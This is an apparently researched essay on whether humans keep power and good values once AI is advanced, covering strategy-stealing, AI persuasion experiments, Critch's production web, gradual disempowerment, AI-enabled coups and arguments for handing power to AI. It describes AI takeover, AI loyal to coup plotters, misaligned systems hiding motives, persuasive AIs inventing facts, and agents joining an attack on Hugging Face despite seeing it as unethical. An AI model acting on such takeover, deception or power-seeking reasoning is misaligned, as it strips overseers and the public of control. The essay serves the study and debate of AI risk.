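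US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, at their November meeting in Shenzhen, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. It also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the agreement wouldn't affect the race for AI supremacy and that Washington was tightening its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

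So rivals can recognise a shared danger and agree on something within months. Their agreement mostly covers how each will supervise its own systems, and nobody has promised to act jointly against an AI that escapes human control. A better test would be a serious incident in which one side has to reveal an embarrassing failure to the other. If the warning arrived within hours and both sides acted on it, Christiano's answer would look much stronger.

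### Changing what people want

Unlike threats and gambles, persuasion changes people's values. It is also a way to attack an aligned AI. If the AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind.

Christiano's defence was for people to stop talking to others except in tightly controlled settings. He doubted that they would accept this. People might be fairly happy to keep a physical distance from anything dangerous, but they would lose much more by cutting themselves off from conversation.

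Christiano was more concerned that some values might be easier to spread than others. For example, it might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, like making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtler set of values. People with the simple ideology could then win by persuasion, and nobody else could copy their strategy. Christiano, who credited Wei Dai with emphasising this problem, ranked it above the fragility of human bodies and minds because it matters even before AI is powerful.

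There is now good evidence that AI is persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points the AI managed:

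| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching was close to literal strategy-stealing, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

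The coached debaters couldn't match the AI's speed. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while they wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. So a person who wants to be as persuasive as such an AI needs an AI of their own.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, compared with an unrelated chat.

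Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, any effect on a new donation was also too small to detect. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and an opinion about one policy is much easier to change than a person's deepest values. The experiments also don't show what an AI could do to someone who talked to it every day for years.

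### Does persuasion favour some values?

If AI persuades equally well for every cause, a majority can copy this strategy like any other. Both sides can use the same kind of AI persuader, and the majority can run 99 times as many. Persuasion weakens the hopeful argument only if the same effort moves people further towards some values than towards others.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. But both argued for the same side, so this doesn't show whether the AI would have done as well for the opposite side. Other studies they cite found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, which suggests that a claim being false does little to stop AI from persuading people of it.

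Their data on accuracy support the same conclusion. Groups of persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted the size of the change better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

An AI willing to invent facts may therefore have an advantage over one that isn't. The advantage could be small when there are many true points to make, and large when the honest case is short or complicated. Researchers could measure it by having one model argue both sides of each question, with and without a rule against false claims, and comparing how far opinion moves in each condition.

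AI developers could be another source of bias. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Even if everyone had equal access to the best model, its developer could tilt a debate this way, and a model with alien values could tilt it by arguing a little less well for causes it opposed.

### Can an AI adviser protect its user?

The experiments suggest that an adviser could slow the conversation down, for example by cutting each incoming message to a few sentences, since the AI's effect fell by about 4 points when it had to write like a human. The adviser could also try to check facts during the conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did afterwards with an automated system that picked out claims and checked them against the web. Labelling a message as AI-generated is unlikely to help, because earlier research they cite found that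 such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

But someone who can't tell whether a stranger's claims are true may not be able to judge an adviser's claims either. Christiano's argument allows people to have aligned advisers because it assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Without that assumption, the adviser could mislead the user just as a stranger could. People who audit AI systems face the same problem, since a misaligned system could try to persuade them that it is safe.

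Even an honest adviser would have to decide which arguments to let its user hear. Christiano wanted people to keep changing their minds in response to some kinds of argument and deliberation, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An adviser that blocked everything that might change its user's values would protect her from manipulation, but it would also keep her from hearing arguments that could show her she was wrong.

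## Would humans stay in control if every AI served its own user?

Some researchers think people could lose control of the world even if every AI system did what its own user asked. This would be like everyone in a football crowd standing up to see better. Each person acts sensibly, but nobody sees any better than before. If these researchers are right, Taylor's third step could fail even after researchers had solved alignment for each individual user.

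### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, told the best-known story of this kind. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines companies that automate until they no longer need people:

1. Competing tech firms sell "management assistants", software that studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
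2. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so the rest automate too.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other faster than any human could. With robot factories that can build almost anything, they eventually need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the *production web*.
4. The companies stop waiting for banks and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Lawyers can't easily show harm either, because the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods.
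5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.
6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humans die out.

Critch then changes who does what, but the ending is always the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

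He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It also hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, says that roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, explain such an outcome better than the choices of particular firms. Fixing one company's AI would then do little good, because another company would take that company's place. Critch wants researchers to work on reducing the competitive pressure as well as on the goals of individual systems.

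### Why a loyal AI would let it happen

In the comments, Christiano said he couldn't see how the story would unfold if the AI systems were aligned. He thought a loyal AI chief executive would join the same fast trades and make about as much money, but the money would still belong to the shareholders. If the company stopped benefiting them, the AI would explain this to the board. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are left over from training on productive business practices, which sounded to Christiano like ordinary misalignment.

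He also thought competition would displace people very slowly. He estimated that if the average saver saved 99% of their income and one person saved 95%, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The fall is smaller, about 31%, if wealth grows in proportion to saving.

Critch replied that the boards would tell their systems to stop consulting them. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The AI warns that it will make more decisions the board dislikes, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement.

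He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small losses compound over many decisions. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners care about, 37% of it remains after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million.

This arithmetic assumes that the owners never correct the course. Christiano answered that an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants, or if it takes people's property and won't return it when they ask. But he agreed that an aligned AI won't automatically be good at bargaining.

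One reader traced the disagreement to how much effort the board meetings take. If a small team can check an AI's work in a couple of days, a company that skips the check has a serious problem with competition, and its AI is only slightly misaligned. If the check takes a large part of the effort that went into training, the company never really had an aligned AI.

Critch then suggested that the most productive parts of rival companies or countries might cooperate and overwhelm the people they were supposed to serve. Christiano asked for an example, and asked why American widget makers would share their methods with Chinese ones when they would earn more by keeping them secret. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But their owners would gain too, so the example doesn't explain how they lose out.

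Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would let this happen. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about two fifths of the world's output. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers wouldn't lie about something so serious, he expected the leaders to learn of the danger in time and to be few enough to make a deal. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system. He gave no calculation for either of these personal estimates.

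Loyal advisers can also be wrong. In a scenario from the same discussion, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems, which recommend automatic retaliation in good faith but misjudge how the other side will respond. The war then moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman thought an AI that powerful should be able to forecast the danger. The scenario's author replied that leaders who had seen a system outperform people in many fields might wrongly assume it was also good at this one.

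Christiano had the stronger argument about companies. But his replies only work if owners can still take back control, and competition could be a reason for them to give up that ability.

### Systems that needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly reliably only because they couldn't thrive without human participation.

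- **Economies.** Companies pay wages because they need workers. If machines do the work more cheaply, output can grow without most people receiving any of it, unless they own something.
- **States.** Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so citizens can put pressure on them by refusing. An automated state could govern efficiently with little of this cooperation.
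- **Cultures.** A creed that made its followers stop working or die out would lose ground to others. Once AI systems produce most of the world's goods and most of its films, songs and arguments, a culture could be bad for people and still spread.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend. People who refuse to go along lose out to those who accept the changes, as in Critch's story.

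States that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. A government that can pay its soldiers by selling oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so less reason to educate or consult them. Some writers expect AI to have the same effect and call it the "intelligence curse", after the economists' "resource curse". The effect isn't inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Where oil has weakened citizens, it has usually strengthened a ruling family or party. The comparison therefore supports the claim that most people could lose power, but not that all humans could.

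Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans could lose control even if each AI is aligned to its user and developer, because people would voluntarily give AI systems more and more power. He knows of no good solution. Researchers also have few ways to measure the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of one route, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The flowchart shows where governments could step in, mainly by making sure people's needs are met after AI has spread, but it gives no numbers for any step.

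### An AI that serves the ministry

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, makes the most detailed case against the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that most people could lose power as their work loses its value. But he thinks the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. He can imagine every human losing power even after researchers have solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

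He reasons that people would still own the capital and hold government office. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful, superintelligent assistants, the assistants would tell them that they were heading for disaster. He sees no reason why they would then go on competing until they had lost everything.

Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that the people nominally in charge of states and large corporations control less than it appears, and are often closer to being servants of those institutions. He expects institutions to train their AI systems to serve the institution's interests rather than any particular person's. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but today the king has almost no say in how the money is used. Similarly, a fully automated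 treasury could collect money in the name of citizens who had no influence over its use.

Kulveit added that if the government's AI systems served the American president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and if they served the state in general, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed.

Other readers disputed the history. Kings didn't lose power through a quiet drift in administration. Parliament's side executed Charles I, a revolution removed James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. The power also went to other people. So the example shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that everyone could lose power without a fight.

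Davidson asked why the people at the top wouldn't notice that the government's AI systems were bypassing them and change the systems' goals. He added that systems aligned to the state should pursue its formal aims, which include protecting its people. This argument holds if the state's written aims match what it rewards. But an AI trained to raise a ministry's budget and satisfy its auditors could do both while serving the public badly.

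One reader of Mowshowitz's essay argued that corrigible AI systems would solve gradual disempowerment, but added that Christiano uses "corrigible" to mean something very different. Corrigible systems would help if they accepted correction from the people they affected, but a system that accepted correction only from a ministry would reproduce the ministry's faults.

The two sides also disagree about whether people would keep control of culture. Davidson expects them to keep it as customers, because people exploited by AI content will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit objected that culture largely determines what customers want. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts in India and Pakistan that influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI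 systems that produced the culture. Another reader thought that even if AI-friendly groups paid for 99% of content, the other 1% might be enough to make pro-human content just as engaging, since there is a limit to how engaging anything can be.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the argument leaves out most of politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they feared. He also criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which only limited resources constrain AI's self-improvement.

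Jedlička argues that what people believe about AI can matter as much as what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expect to lose control could set off a major conflict before any AI is able to take control. He calls this a "social singularity". He concludes that the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual scenarios allow, but he doesn't claim that the conflict would leave humans in control.

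This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable. But opposition has often relied on strikes, tax revolts and soldiers refusing orders, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose these means of resistance. Opposition would be most effective early, while employers and governments still need people. Davidson suggests that much of the work on this risk can wait until the problem appears. He is right that people will understand the problem better by then, but they may have less power to do anything about it.

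Loyal advisers might fail to raise the alarm for several reasons. Davidson suggested one when he tried to make the best case for the other side. Companies might find that truthful AI sells badly because it criticises its users, their politics and the companies themselves. Most people would then use systems that played down the danger, and would take warnings from other systems as attacks. In Anthropic's data on Claude, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had left them with a false belief, which suggests how such a market could start. But an AI that hides a disaster from its user isn't serving that user's preferences-on-reflection, so in this scenario people choose something other than loyal AI, even though researchers know how to build it.

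Leaders might also hear the warning and make things worse anyway. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined someone who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleases with what they own afterward. Each deal like this puts pressure on others to make one, because those who refuse may have too little power left to protect what they care about. He added that people who could all gain by cooperating still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it. Another commenter noted that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones.

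Davidson didn't think this explained why a small group would fail for so long. The same people would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they would have AI to help them negotiate. He also expected millions of AIs doing research to improve alignment during the years of the decline, unless they were sabotaging the work.

### A hundred voters

An invented example shows when competition between loyal AI systems makes humans lose power overall and when it only moves power between them. A hundred voters own equal shares of a public fund of 1,000 units, or 10 units each. Every voter has an AI that can win its user a favour worth 1 unit, such as a subsidy, from the fund. All 100 voters share the cost of each favour equally.

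| What each favour costs the fund | User's gain from their own favour | Voters' total after 100 favours | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, which goes to the user | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 units, of which one is wasted | 0.98 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 units, of which one goes to a company that no person controls | 0.98 | 900 | 100 |

When nothing is wasted, the favours cancel out if everyone gets one. If only 51 voters have an AI good enough to win a favour, the result is a transfer between humans, in which each of the 51 ends up 0.49 units ahead and each of the other 49 loses 0.51.

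Waste leaves everyone with 9 units instead of 10, but humans still own all that is left. Critch's exhausted farmland and water would be an extreme case of waste, in which humans lose what they need to live without anyone else gaining power over them.

Only the company's gain reduces the human share. After five rounds on the same terms, the company would hold 500 units, as much as all the voters together, and Taylor's copying theorem would no longer protect the voters. But this can happen only if the company can keep property that no person can reclaim. If its AI served shareholders who could collect the money, the 100 units would still belong to humans. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any AI-run company, unless there was strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned.

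An AI that considers only its user's next favour will correctly report a gain of 0.98. A better adviser would add that everyone would keep 10 units if the voters banned favours, and that a simple majority could impose the ban on everyone. A single electorate with honest advisers should therefore be able to stop the loss. If 70 voters preferred an AI that told them the favours were harmless, the other 30 would lose the vote. Those 30 could still invest their own money as well as anyone, but no strategy would let them achieve what a majority can by voting.

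Coordination is harder if the 100 voters live in four countries of 25 that share the fund but make their own laws:

| Which countries ban favours | Units per person in countries with a ban | Units per person in countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10 | – |
| Three | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| One | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| None | – | 9 |

Each country's people are half a unit better off without a ban, whatever the other countries do. Loyal advisers who looked at one year at a time would therefore recommend against a ban, and everyone would end up with 9. With only two countries, each would break even on allowing its own favours, because its people would bear half of the loss. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the number of independent decision-makers. Davidson's objection assumes a handful of leading countries and companies, while his best case for the other side assumes about 20 leading AI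 companies and several rival blocs.

As Davidson expects, the agreement can hold if the countries face the same choice repeatedly. A country that secretly broke a four-way ban would gain half a unit per person each year, but once the others found out and dropped their own bans, its people would have one unit less each year than under the agreement. This threat deters cheating only if the others can detect it, which Davidson says may be difficult even for AI inspectors. To check that another country's system will keep a promise, an inspector would have to examine the system's training data and code, and that country may refuse because it can't be sure the inspector won't report what it learns to a rival.

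## If humans keep the power, will human values shape the future?

Imagine that humans and their AI systems avoid these traps and reach the age of space settlement with 80% of the world's power. By the last step of Taylor's argument, they then get roughly 80% of the cosmic endowment. How good the future is also depends on what each side does with its share:

*V* = *h* × *q* + (1 − *h*) × *u*

Here *h* is the human share, *q* is the value humans get from each unit of resources, as a fraction of the most possible, and *u* is the same fraction for AI systems with alien values. Taylor's argument is about *h*. If *q* is 100% and *u* is zero, an 80% human share gives a future worth 80% of the best possible one. If *q* is 10% and *u* is 5%, the same share gives 9%, and raising it to 90% would add only half a percentage point.

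In the comments on Christiano's 2019 essay, Wei Dai pointed out that people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" both for the claim that humans can match a rival's influence and for the stronger claim that this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome.

Even a side's share of power only roughly predicts its share of territory. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano observed that most resources are still unclaimed. If one country is ten years ahead of another in technology, he expects it to reach space first and claim more there in the very long run. So a side with 20% of the power and a head start might get more than 20% of the stars.

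### Which humans?

Taylor counts humans as keeping all the power even if one person rules everyone else. An AI that gains power for its principal does so whoever the principal is, which could be a president or the head of an AI company.

People who wanted to seize a country have always needed help from others who could refuse. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with a 95% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.6%. If copies of one AI model hold those posts, they will probably all make the same decision, and if the model was trained to obey the plotter, they will go along. Real officers influence each other, and a plotter can manage without a few of them, so 0.6% is too low. But loyal AI still removes the need to win over many people, and does so more completely the better it is aligned to a single principal.

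In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter imagined AI systems taking over a country on someone's orders and then handing that person power. This would at least be evidence that alignment was working. But the commenter thought such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter has to trust the AI to do the job and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time.

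Developers could train AI systems to refuse this kind of order. That would restore some of the protection that reluctant officers provide, but the AI would then be loyal to something besides its principal, such as the law.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or small group. He first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely than anyone watches a person. He also finds current models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

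The average person doesn't seize power, though, and the average AI might not either. With some invented scores for how well each would use the universe, AI systems might average 70 with a standard deviation of 30, because nobody knows much about their future values. Humans might average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve and only those below 40 seize power, the ranking reverses:

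| | Average score of all | Average score of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 70 | 24 |
| Humans | 60 | 36 |

Davidson drew a graph like this but argued that it was misleading. In his view, whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on how far it respects the law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on what it wants in the long run. An AI takeover would therefore mean that training the AI to cooperate had failed, but training it to have good values might have partly succeeded, in which case its score would be higher than 24.

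He expects a human usurper to be much worse than the average person. Usurpers are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. A human is also more likely than an AI to make an enormous mistake, although a human who followed AI advice might not.

His note also argues the other side. Most humans value happiness, love and friendship, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth has less reason to mistreat anyone. Future AI systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks like software engineering, which could give them a drive to make progress and use resources efficiently. A universe shaped by those drives might contain little that humans value. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded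 that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

Davidson's premise that AI systems are nicer than people is the part of his argument most open to doubt. He concedes that training rewards them for *appearing* nice. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 recognised the attack as unethical and joined it anyway, so an AI's niceness in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with power.

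### Do human values survive the next generation?

Even a democratic humanity won't keep its present values for a million years. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, says that children copy their parents' values very imperfectly. Institutions have the same difficulty, because a foundation's founder has to hire staff, who over time pull its aims back towards those of the people available to hire.

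Christiano's explanation of why people should fear AI values more than their grandchildren's began with how much his own values depend on accident. He was more willing to keep values that came from being human than values that came from his childhood, and least willing to keep values that depended on his current blood sugar. Grandchildren have different childhoods but the same biology. He also felt some obligation to support the values of his peers. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be worse than his own by perhaps a factor of ten, and probably not by a factor of a thousand.

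An AI's values don't share that biological origin, and they may also be harder to change later. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said that a distribution of values can be "sticky", because anything that pursues a goal effectively can entrench itself. He thought a botched handover from humans to AI systems was the easiest way, apart from extinction, to make civilisation permanently worse.

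Christiano made exceptions to his optimism about humans. When Wei Dai questioned the 2013 essay, Christiano agreed that human values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, a possibility the essay hadn't addressed. In 2019 he added that he worried that people who don't understand or care about the long term might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

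Shared biology may not protect human values for long either. In a later online debate about Christiano's views, one reader argued that people's basic aims last and only the means change. A caveman, he said, would pity modern people for lacking caves and campfires until he learned that houses were warmer. Another reader replied that genetically engineered people, or minds running on computers, would differ from us far more than we differ from cavemen. Davidson points out that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that humans who stay in control may revise their morals again.

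### Does competition favour people who care about the future?

*Why might the future be good?* argues that competition won't weed out kindness once agents can plan far ahead, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will also gather resources first.

Competition of this kind selects for patience among other people as well as investors. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and some politicians work on what government will look like in a century instead of on the next election. People's wishes about their own near future gradually lose influence. Christiano thought the values that remained would look much like people's stated moral views.

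He also claimed that altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. He used "value" to mean roughly the number of happy lives. Selfish people can make good lives for themselves, but they have little reason to create large populations. They also have little reason to check that the minds doing the work enjoy anything, so they might fill the universe with machines that feel nothing.

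The same selection that favours a patient altruist also favours a patient paperclip maximiser, so the argument is less reassuring for humans than it first appears. If humans have already kept their share, the argument can be used to predict which human values will win. Wei Dai also doubted that people could build planners with stable values in time, and thought that any they did build might be too inefficient to survive among other designs.

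The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also worries that, even after researchers have solved alignment, good values might lose to "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. Suppose two groups are settling the galaxy. At each star, the locust-like group turns everything into ten new probes, while the other group builds nine and keeps the rest for its people. After 20 rounds, the second group launches only about an eighth as many probes as the first.

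Christiano's reasoning suggests that the second group should also build ten probes, then look after its people once the expansion is over. That works for a goal that can wait, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. It doesn't help people who are alive during the expansion, or satisfy anyone who objects to suffering along the way. So competition may favour patient values in general but still put some of the best values at a disadvantage.

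*Should we expect the future to be good?* questions Christiano's conclusion because people with good values might gain influence and still fail to make the future go well. It also argues that too many unknown factors will shape the future for anyone to give a precise probability that it will be good.

### When half the universe is enough

With trade, people can get much more of what they want than their share of space suggests.

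Suppose two parties each hold half of the space near Earth and half of distant space. Nearby space makes up 90% of what the first party wants and distant space 10%, while the second party's weights are reversed. If both keep what they have, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they trade so that the first has all of nearby space and the second has all of distant space, each gets 90%.

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a deal of this kind in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Present human values would govern the region around Earth, and AI systems would use distant space to produce as much value as possible. The blogger thinks this would look good by the standards of both common sense and people who care about the universe as a whole.

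The parties gain nothing from swapping resources if they want the same ones equally. An AI that wants paperclips and a human who wants as many happy minds as possible may both want every unit of energy, wherever it is, in which case each gets 50%.

Depending on its values, a civilisation might get far less than half of what it wants from half the universe. If it wants to run one enormous computation, for example, half the energy might get it only a quarter of what it wants. Two such civilisations would rather toss a coin for the whole universe, which gives each an expected 50% of what it wants, than split the universe and get 25% each. But someone who wants a good life for a few billion people could be fully satisfied with a tiny share, and would lose almost nothing if the human share fell from 99% to 10%.

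### Values that object to what others do

Other people's use of their share can also make matters worse. Bentham's Bulldog uses two theories from population ethics to show how large the disagreement can be. On *totalism*, the best population is the one with the most total welfare. On *critical-level* theories, a new life is an improvement only if its welfare is above a certain level.

The table compares four ways to use the same resources, with invented numbers and a critical level of 5. The critical-level score subtracts 5 from each person's welfare, then adds up the results.

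| Population | Value on totalism | Value on the critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people with a welfare of 25 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 people with a welfare of 2 | 20,000 | −30,000 |
| Half the resources on each | 12,500 | −13,000 |
| 2,500 people with a welfare of 5.5 | 13,750 | 1,250 |

If a totalist and a critical-level theorist each take half the resources and do what they think best, the critical-level theorist regards the result as far worse than an empty universe. The last row is better than this split on both theories, so the two have a reason to agree on it. But each has to give up their favourite plan and trust the other to keep the bargain. The human share is 100% in every row.

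Even if humans keep control, the future might fall far short of the best possible one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls moral views "fussy" if they imply that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. He also discusses value as a product of factors, such as how many people exist and how well their lives go. If there are five such factors and humans get each of them 60% right, the future is worth about 8% of the best one, though it might still look wonderful to the people living in it.

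The same essays discuss whether most people will aim at what is good, and how much compromise could achieve if they don't. The example of the two theories suggests that compromise could achieve a lot, but only if somebody wants it. If most owners spend their galaxies on themselves, the few supporters of a moral theory have little to offer in trade.

### Handing over power on purpose

Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people won't care enough about reaching the best future, since they could already ask philosophers how to do the most good and hardly anyone does. If a superintelligent adviser told them the answer, they might not believe it or might not care. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future built on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that an unguided future, which human control would probably produce, would have less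 than 10% of the value of the compromise. Human control would then give a *q* below 1% in the formula for *V*.

The essay therefore recommends that humans eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about morality and change their values when they find good reasons to. If there are no moral facts to discover, these systems would act like a parliament. For example, if 50% of people turned out to be totalists after reflection and 20% critical-level theorists, those theories would get 50% and 20% of the seats.

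Before the handover, people would need strong evidence that the AI wasn't hiding its motives. They would also need to test its judgement on smaller matters like running a company, and could ask professional philosophers to compare the AI with the best human thinkers.

The figures are guesses, and the tests are hard to pass. People who can't settle questions of population ethics themselves will struggle to tell whether an AI has found the right answer or is arguing well for the wrong one. An AI that did pass would probably be safe enough for Taylor's purposes as well. Humans could then choose to hand power to that AI, but only if they still held it. But Bentham's Bulldog worries that steps to prevent a handover now would make a good one less likely later.

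### Must alien values be bad?

Taylor treats power that goes to alien values as lost. In 2018 Christiano asked whether some unaligned AI systems might do something worthwhile with the universe. He called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0% and an aligned AI is worth 100%, a good successor has a *u* above 90%.

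Christiano's best guess was that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value that people lost by building it, though he said more thought could change this estimate to zero or to more than 90%. He warned against confusing whether an AI deserves kindness with whether what it wants is good. A conscious AI could deserve protection from suffering and still want a worthless universe. He thought picturing AI as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit was just as realistic as picturing it as humanity's children, as optimists often do. Developers may make such a system very good at winning sympathy.

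He admitted that his main candidate for a good successor was strange. People would simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation, test whether that civilisation would treat others decently in the same position, and, if it passed, give it control of the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to risk extinction by building an AI it couldn't align.

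One reader objected that people don't understand alien societies well enough to predict their behaviour. Christiano answered that the simulators could rerun events under many conditions and even ask the aliens for help. Another reader thought that a civilisation chosen for its decency was aligned in the sense that matters, so the example didn't show that alien values could be good.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* responds that people's pessimism often comes from a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser. It finds that if the best future is the one with the most total welfare, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and possibly close to neutral. A commenter rejected part of the argument, arguing that most future minds probably won't exist as a by-product of economic activity. Christiano had similarly argued that if an AI wants something that happens to be conscious, the amount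 of good experience will probably be small compared with what a civilisation could create on purpose.

*u* could also be negative. An indifferent AI might create huge numbers of suffering minds because they were useful workers. It might also take stars that another civilisation would have used well, in which case human extinction without an AI would have been better for the universe.

Christiano preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned system that was probably a good successor, because people with an aligned AI can think for longer before doing anything irreversible, and could still decide to create the successor later. How much the extra time helps depends on who holds power in the meantime. A ruler who is certain of his own values won't use it to reconsider them, and an AI that serves him perfectly won't make him do so.
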